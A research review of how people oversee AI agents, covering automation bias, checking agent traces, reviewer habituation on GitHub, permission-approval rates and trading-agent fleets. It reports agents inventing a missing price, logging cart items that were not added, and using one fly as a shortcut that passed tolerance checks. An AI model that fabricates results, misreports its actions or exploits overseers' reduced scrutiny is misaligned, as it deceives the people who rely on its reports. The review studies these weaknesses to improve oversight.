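More recent experiments give people advice from an AI system and make some of it wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, about a third of them in healthcare. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

People make two kinds of error with such advice. In an error of *commission*, they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, like the accountant who never opened the hotel receipt. In an error of *omission*, they fail to act because the system did not alert them to a problem, as when an accountant misses a duplicate claim that the agent did not flag.

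Wrong automated advice can make people much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested score for each one. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians read heart tracings with automated diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among those specializing in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the rest.

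Automation bias can occur when a system displays only a suggested score, which is about as little activity as a system can display, so the bias doesn't require a lot of activity. If volume matters, it makes the existing bias worse.

The more experienced radiologists made fewer errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common in all groups. Matzen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people had more trouble noticing targets an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. A long work report may have the same weakness, since a reader can check the findings it includes but gets no hint of the ones that are missing.

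Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias. In one of them, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to use an algorithm's scores to decide on teachers' contracts. People tended to follow a low score when it fitted a stereotype, and were more inclined to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name and a similar score. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so their review cannot show how common the problem is in AI-assisted work generally.

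### Load, reliability and the cost of checking

According to an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Romeo and Conti summarize, automation bias depends more on mental load than on the number of tasks, and can occur even with a single task. Lyell and Coiera also point to *verification complexity*, which is how hard it is to confirm that a system is working correctly. The harder this is, the more likely people are to trust the system when they shouldn't. Volume could matter here because verifying 60 steps takes more work than verifying six.

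An invented example shows how load, reliability and checking time together affect whether a check is worth doing. An agent gets one report in ten wrong, and each error that slips through later takes two hours to repair. A check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, so it is worth doing because it avoids an average of 9.6 minutes of repair (0.1 × 0.8 × 120). Each of the other rows changes one thing.

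| Situation | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.6 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| The agent gets only one report in 25 wrong | 3.8 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Urgent work makes each minute of checking count double | 9.6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| A longer trace triples the time a check takes | 9.6 minutes | 15 minutes | No |

In the last row, the overseer's opinion of the agent is unchanged, but they no longer check its reports. One report in 10 now goes through with an error, up from one in 50. Skipping the check is sensible if the overseer would have to spend their own time on the repair. If the principal bears the loss instead, the overseer has even less reason to check, and the principal may not know that the checking has stopped.

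People rarely do this calculation, but they seem to respond to how much time and effort checking takes. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide, though this effect was weaker in spatial reasoning tasks. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, for example by having people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. This reduced their acceptance of wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but people trusted and preferred the less demanding systems.

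More checking also tends to improve decisions. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied people who selected job candidates with an AI dashboard, and found that those who reviewed its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Highly condensed charts made people check less but did not make their decisions worse.

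These experiments support each link in the argument separately, but none tested whether lengthening an agent's record makes people check it less well.

### Twelve people and a web-browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, studied how people check a *computer-use agent*, which operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and knew something about agents.

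In the first study, each person ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

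The one failure with the pizza came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the error in seconds by looking in the cart, but the log seemed to make that unnecessary.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

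Some errors got through even though participants had noticed them. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." An overseer's willingness to act on a doubt can therefore matter as much as the ability to notice a problem.

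Nine of the twelve participants found the agent's text, plans and screenshots verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. But no group saw a shorter trace, so the study cannot show that its length caused the participants' errors. The agent also made many mistakes, and some participants might have missed them in any format.

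### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize a trace. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* format was a short text with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark next to each requirement the agent had met.

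Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks. Two of the three answers in each format were wrong.

| Format | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time |
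|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People were worst at judging wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasized the agent's process most. However, 39% and 65% are only 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each format also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification, which may explain some of its advantage.

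Six of the twelve people explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Four people, possibly including some of those six, pointed to the presence of evidence. One of them accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

A reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer because wrong answers often come from one too. For the aquarium task, a good plan is to look up the daily price and the price of a pass, then compare the totals. The plan looks just as good if the agent invents the youth price as if it finds it. If 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones came from reasonable-looking processes, and half of all answers were right, seeing such a process would raise the chance of a right answer only from 50% to 53%. A longer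 list of sensible steps would not help unless wrong runs were less likely to produce one.

### The redesigned display

The third study compared the original trace with a new display built around the specification. It kept the whole trace and added highlights, requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the agent's findings contradicted it.

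Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. The counts in this table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
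|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores and corrects for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People who caught an error did so faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), though the time saved across all answers was only about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), or two more correct judgments out of 48. Both were about answers that were right, so the new display did not help people catch more errors.

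The new display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (*g* = 0.85). With the original display, they were less sure of those answers than of the right ones, and a manager could have used that doubt to decide which accepted answers to recheck. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both, so their doubts no longer helped identify the errors.

This finding is far from certain because it rests on 11 missed errors per display. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero, and the intervals for time and accuracy all include zero. The loss of confidence after accepting a right answer could easily be due to chance.

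The check marks may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand to match the trace, even when it was wrong, so a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green check mark. An automated version could add its own mistakes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer reasoned that the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

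The new display put more material on the screen, so testing it could not establish whether less would help. Five participants still found the amount to verify overwhelming. People often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This is to be expected given the effort checking takes, and it means an agent can pass many checks without anyone examining the doubtful step.

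These participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers even though they had only one task at a time, whereas people in the flight simulator who had only one task missed very few failures. A simulator malfunction was presumably easier to recognize than an agent's wrong answer, which can look much like a right one. Reducing overseers' distractions may therefore help less with agents than it did with aircraft automation.

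The participants also worked for a technology company and had used agents before, so they may have been better than most users at checking. Many redid part of the task in the browser, which the researchers think may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in everyday use. Several said they would not make that effort at work. An agent that is wrong half the time should also keep people more alert than one that is wrong once in 20 runs. But nobody in the study lost anything by accepting a wrong answer.

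### What people use a trace for

Showing people an agent's steps still seems worthwhile, because the steps help them find their way through its work. In the first of the three studies, four participants said that when they returned to a task, summaries and records helped them understand what had happened. In the second study, six people used the agent's process to find errors or gaps. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, although the task required this.

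People also got lost when a summary left out the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations. Participants liked the full Magentic-UI interface least, but the eight who ranked the formats for checking put it first on average because of its detail. This ranking reflects only their impression, since the study did not measure their accuracy with the full interface alone.

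Research on older kinds of agents is also more favorable to showing people more information about the agent. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes two studies of software agents for military operators of unmanned vehicles. The designers based the interfaces on a model of what an operator needs to know about an agent. Greater transparency could improve the operators' performance and help them calibrate their trust. It increased their trust only up to a point, and adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not increase it further.

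This result doesn't conflict with the findings on Magentic-UI, because transparency and activity volume are different. An agent that states its goal, reasons and doubts in three lines can be more transparent than one that lists 60 clicks.

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, participants said they trusted a result more when the agent explained in plain language how it had produced it, but they still wanted to see images or plots. In one session, the agent picked an unsuitable method for outlining cells, and the cells came out large. A biologist can spot this error in an image, but the step "outline the cells" would look normal in a list of the agent's actions.

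Some of those analyses also came with checks by an AI reviewer. Participants only glanced at these checks in 13 of the 18 events that involved them, and inspected them closely in four. A check that people barely read may still be useful if it corrects the agent, but it adds to the amount of activity shown without adding much human oversight.

### A direct test of step count

None of the experiments described here showed people the same result with different numbers of steps or tool calls, and a limited search found no others that did. Such an experiment would be needed to find out whether the number of steps itself affects people. The closest are the experiments on the length of explanations, which varied the reasons given for an answer but not a record of actions.

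*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) comes close to such a test. One group sees only an AI system's advice, while a second sees the same kind of advice along with the system's intermediate steps and answers. Two more groups also work through the steps themselves before seeing the advice, and one of these rates how useful each document is. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of seeing the steps, but not whether 40 steps have a different effect from ten. The intermediate answers also contain information that could help people judge the advice.

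A cleaner experiment would add steps that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as searches that found nothing, and count how many right and wrong answers people accept. It could also give some people a few minutes and others as long as they want, to separate two ways volume might do harm. If volume impresses people, they should accept more wrong answers with the longer trace even when they have plenty of time. If it mainly makes checking slower, the longer trace should lead them to accept more wrong answers mostly when time is short.

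The experiment would also have to last longer than an hour to detect habituation. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), a review of research on how people work with AI, criticizes the field for relying on short, single-session experiments that cannot show how trust changes. So far, most evidence on habituation comes from workplace records, such as those of code reviewers whose scrutiny declines.

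## Records of reviewers and users at work

GitHub keeps a dated record of every review of a pull request, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months and see whether that person checks agents' work less closely after reviewing more of it. Companies that sell agents hold similar records of how often users approve or stop an agent's actions. Neither kind of record shows what a person read before clicking "approve".

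### Rising approval and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Most of the code came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. A reviewer can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

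They also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled. The table compares the first and last groups. The share of comment-only reviews is 100% minus the shares of the other two outcomes.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
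| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Most of the extra approvals replaced comment-only reviews, and the rest replaced requests for changes. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. That includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read the code more slowly or carefully.

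### What the controls rule out

Approval might have risen because of something that affected every reviewer during those months. To check, Yu and colleagues predicted each person's approvals from both the date and the number of agent reviews the person had done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with date for only 46%. However, each person's review count rises over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

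Later pull requests were about the same size as earlier ones, measured by the median number of changed lines, but they could have been easier to approve for other reasons.

The most informative control is a set of 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. Of the reviewers, 728 had also reviewed agents' code. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below approval of agents' code, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

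This pattern would also appear if agents' code improved and people's code did not, so it doesn't show that reviewers had become careless about agents. Among reviewers who had worked with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9 to 10 points). Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, rather than one particular agent. But the developers of all these agents released updates during 2025. Among repeat reviewers as a whole, only the rise for Copilot was clearly different from zero.

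A team may also get better code from the same agent as the team learns to instruct it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed a developer who constantly improves a file of instructions for the agent and calls it "the most important asset". If reviewers' teams did the same, the code would improve as the reviewers gained experience, and controlling for the date would not reveal the improvement.

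### Earned trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good (earned trust), they may have had too much code waiting for review (backlog), or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews (habituation).

The longer delays fit a growing backlog. However, if reviewers were approving code to clear a queue, pull requests that waited longer should have been more likely to be approved, and they were not detectably so. Backlog and habituation could also work together, and the researchers conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the data best.

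Their main reason is that approvals rose while comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate increased by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate was stable wrote about the same number. The researchers argue that reviewers whose trust was earned would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

The number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to find, which weakens that argument. A reviewer who reads every line and comments on every flaw will write 22% fewer comments if the code has 22% fewer flaws. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), another study of agents' pull requests, had to count pull requests approved this way as unreviewed because it could not distinguish them from those nobody had reviewed.

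The study's biggest gap is that it did not measure the quality of the code. In an invented example of why this matters, a reviewer sees 100 pull requests in each of two periods and approves 30 in the first and 37 in the second.

| | Sound pull requests | Sound ones approved | Flawed ones approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 40 | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Second period, if the code improved | 50 | 35 | 2 | 37 |
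| Second period, if the reviewer checked less | 40 | 30 | 7 | 37 |

If the code improved, a reviewer who is as strict as before has fewer flaws to comment on. If the reviewer checked less, more than three times as many flawed changes are approved. GitHub's records of approvals and comments could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many approved changes later caused problems.

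Habituation remains plausible, especially since laboratory studies have found similar complacency, but the study doesn't establish it. The researchers recommend precautions anyway, such as rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

The study also cannot show whether a change of 3,000 lines gets a more lenient review than one of 30, because it tracks how many agent pull requests a person has reviewed. Large changes may even make reviewers suspicious. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% said they pay more attention to whether a change is needlessly large or complex when much of it is AI-generated. But 55% found large changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

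By another measure, people now check agents' code more often. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. Projects that skipped some reviews did so more often for changes to tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests they chose what to review based on risk. More pull requests may therefore get a review even if the average review has become less thorough.

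### The wording of reviewers' comments

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive before their approval rates rose. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this pattern in 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often reviewers mentioned specific code or files, and whether they asked a question or called for a change.

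None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. The share of comments that asked for something was 73% in the earliest group and 71% in the latest, and the average length stayed between 16 and 20 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as substantial as before. This is some evidence that they weren't reviewing carelessly, though they could still have read some pull requests carefully and approved others at a glance.

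Changes in how specific the comments were did not give the expected early warning either. They only weakly predicted later changes in approval, while changes in approval helped predict later changes in specificity. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would explain, but different people changed in different ways, and some may have been commenting on different code.

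The follow-up also describes approval of human-written code as having no clear trend, whereas the first paper describes it as declining. Either description is evidence against general leniency.

### Approving and interrupting

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, such as to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

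In a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This experiment comes closer than the GitHub records to measuring habituation, because the experimenters knew the right answer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

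Experience with an agent also changes how people supervise it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something seems wrong.

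If that is right, fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. But manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent works well for. And a higher rate of interruption doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments.

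Users can also object after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 56% when user and agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Better code is the less convincing explanation, because the code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line, although the projects may have differed.

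Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how they check an agent's code and its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. This is evidence against the idea that developers were simply changing how they oversee agents, though it relies on self-reports.

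Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could have mattered because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

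### What people say they look at

The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many put their effort in beforehand by writing instructions, agreeing on a plan and splitting the task into small pieces. Afterwards, they often checked the plan, ran tests and skimmed the rest. One said, "I just look at the plan," which fits with how often Claude Code users reject plans.

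Checking the plan is quicker than reading the code, but it only works if the agent followed the plan. Passing tests are convincing only if they cover what matters. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though both agents could make the same mistake. Developers also checked work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code for serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so developers elsewhere may have different habits.

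In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of AI when they accept its work without careful evaluation. Common reasons were time pressure, low stakes and past success. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

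Long exchanges with an agent did not necessarily involve much thought. One participant described conversations that were mostly "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight. A manager who judges overseers by how many messages they send would make the same mistake as a principal who judges an agent by how many tool calls it makes.

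The researchers then tested this with 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied checks did not catch. The recorded results cover 71 attempts at these tasks:

| What participants did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
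| Produced evidence that could reveal the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the flaw, by any route | 28 |

Almost all participants did some extra checking, but this often meant only rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the flaw remained, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Successful attempts took longer than unsuccessful ones (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8) and included a larger share of time without typing. Those pauses may have been spent reading or thinking, which a record of clicks and comments would miss. This is another reason why fewer comments may not mean less scrutiny.

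The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. A single success may have made them relax, but the second group had only six people, so the result is very uncertain.

### Checking the method in a biology lab

Reading everything an agent did can take longer than the task seems to warrant. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart.

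Judging an agent only by its answer can also mislead. In a computational biology lab that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent initially passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went back over the agent's steps. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

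For another task, Ryo used a plot to check the agent's analysis of how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the plot should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something is wrong with the data or the analysis. A biologist can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log. But if the agent misaligns two files by one video frame, each label ends up on the wrong moment and the plot still looks plausible.

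## Whether more activity goes with better results

A reviewer takes little extra risk by checking a busy agent less if that agent is also better at its job. Trading offers a fairly clean test of whether busier agents are better, because every closed trade shows a profit or a loss. Results can also be checked in coding benchmarks, which come with tests, and in company records of what engineers deliver. None of the researchers who studied these records measured whether people trusted the busier agents more, so the evidence covers only whether volume indicates competence.

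### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their owners. Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, the laboratory that built both systems.

The first fleet traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. It had 3,505 vaults (accounts that held real money), each with its own agent. About every five minutes, an agent chose whether to buy or sell one of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on their popularity) or just observe the market. The agents made 7.5 million decisions and about 300,000 transactions, or about one transaction for every 25 decisions.

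Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit. The median return was 0.492, which seems to mean a typical vault kept about half its money. Owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the larger vaults presumably did better than the smaller ones. The contest also made losses likely by charging a high fee on every trade and periodically eliminating the weakest coin.

The second fleet started in June and was still running in mid-August, with around 100 agents active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Over 231,638 turns they made 14,596 trades, mostly in practice accounts that started with $10,000 of pretend money and used live prices. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000 in real and pretend money combined.

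Agents in both fleets did no better than chance at predicting whether a price would rise or fall, so neither fleet had a *directional edge*. Barton and colleagues sorted the second fleet's agents by strategy, prompt and cohort, and found no group with a reliably positive return.

Activity other than trading did not help either. An extra 770,000 tokens of background information made no detectable difference to a model's top picks, and a research subagent's recommendations had no detectable value in 120 cases. Agents that wrote more often to their memory files tended to earn slightly less.

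Some activity that an owner might read as caution went with worse results. When a bet with borrowed money loses enough, the exchange closes it by force, which traders call a *liquidation*. In 45% of the turns in which agents opened a position, they stated how far the price was from liquidation. They bet just as much as agents that skipped this step, and 5.8% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to mention the distance when they were about to take a big risk.

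### Trading frequency and losses

Owners in both fleets set the trading frequency on a scale from 1 to 5 and wrote their strategy in plain text. Busy agents therefore often had owners who had asked for frequent trading, unlike the fund managers who trade without information to keep their clients.

In the second fleet, the median return was +0.23% for positions that agents held for at least a day and −0.15% for those they held for less than an hour. This doesn't prove that holding positions longer improves returns. Bets that go badly tend to end early, so the positions that last a day are partly the ones in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

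Activity is most clearly linked to loss among *momentum* agents, which buy assets that have recently risen in price. Those at the highest frequency setting accounted for about 11% of the 6,400 closed positions but 62% of the liquidations. The position counts in the first and last rows of this table are estimates based on that 11% figure.

| Agents | Closed positions | Liquidations | Share liquidated |
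|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, highest frequency | about 700 | 128 | 18% |
| Momentum, lower frequency | 411 | 0 | 0% |
| All other strategies | about 5,300 | 77 | 1.5% |

The 205 liquidations accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades, so this one combination of settings was very costly. The difference between the first two rows is much too large to be chance, but owners chose their own settings, and those who chose the most frequent trading may also have wanted bigger risks. The frequency setting is also only a rough guide to how often an agent traded, because owners' written instructions frequently overrode it.

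Barton and colleagues also compared prompts and found that agents given one urging restraint scored 0.52 points higher, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.97. Those agents intervened least often, and across the prompts, more intervention tended to go with a lower score (correlation −0.72). The researchers call this result provisional because they have had to retract similar claims before.

They also calculated that a program that closed every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have earned 0.39 percentage points more per position than the agents did with their own decisions. Most of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations, and none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

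Activity does not explain everything that went wrong. Over four days in August, human traders on the same exchange held their positions about as long as the agents did (a median of 2.2 hours versus 2.1), but made money on 50% of them, compared with 41% for the agents. The humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favor successful accounts.

All of these figures come from the operator, though a company has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own agents trade. In the practice accounts, large orders did not move the price and liquidations came later than they would have on the real exchange, so the same trades would probably have lost more with real money. Nearly all the agents in each fleet ran on one language model, and other models might trade differently.

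### What trades without an edge cost

An agent that guesses no worse than chance still loses money if it pays for each trade. The first fleet paid 2.3% per swap. A *round trip* into a coin and back takes two swaps, so if the price has not changed, the agent is left with 95.5% of its money (0.977 × 0.977). The coin has to rise by 4.8% for the agent to break even.

The table shows how much of an account's money remains after several round trips that each use all of it, assuming that price gains and losses cancel out. The last column uses the second fleet's standard fee of 0.055% per trade and assumes no borrowing.

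| Round trips | Left at 2.3% per swap | Left at 0.055% per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 79% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 98.9% |
| 30 | 25% | 96.8% |

At the higher fee, ten round trips cost more than a third of the capital, while an agent that makes no trades keeps all of it. At the lower fee, pointless trading costs almost nothing. Agents that moved only part of their money at a time would have lost it more slowly. The first fleet traded about $20 million in total, which at 2.3% comes to roughly $460,000 in fees.

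The second fleet would have lost $148,000 even without fees, according to Barton and colleagues, so fees explain only about a third of its losses and the trades themselves explain the rest. For example, its agents borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, and often held profitable positions until they lost money.

Human investors show the effect of costs more clearly. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, compared with 16.4% for the average household and 17.9% for the market. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same. The frequent traders were apparently no worse at picking stocks, but their extra trades didn't earn enough to cover the costs. The professional fund managers, by contrast,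 did better after years in which they traded more, so whether heavy trading is a good sign can depend on who is trading.

### A more favorable result for trading agents

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, are more optimistic. They tested four trading agent designs on five language models each, using simulated accounts and live prices in August and September 2025. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The researchers conclude that AI agents consistently beat buying an asset and keeping it.

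Their own results are more mixed. Buying and holding Tesla shares returned 46.9%, while the best of the 20 combinations of agent design and model returned 40.8%. Only two of the 20 beat buying and holding bitcoin. The agents did better with shares in the drug company BioMarin, which fell 6.9%, because many avoided the loss or bet on the fall.

How often an agent traded had no simple relation to how much it earned. InvestorAgent, the design that traded frequently, had the best results on Tesla but lost money on bitcoin. HedgeFundAgent mostly bet on bitcoin falling and stuck to that view. It gained 39.7% on ether and lost 29.2% on Tesla.

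The benchmark is also a poor test of whether more trading goes with better results. Its formula for returns leaves out fees, so needless trades cost nothing. It gives a "hold" a return of zero for the day, even though Qian and colleagues define holding as keeping the current position. An agent that held a rising stock would therefore get no credit for that day's gain.

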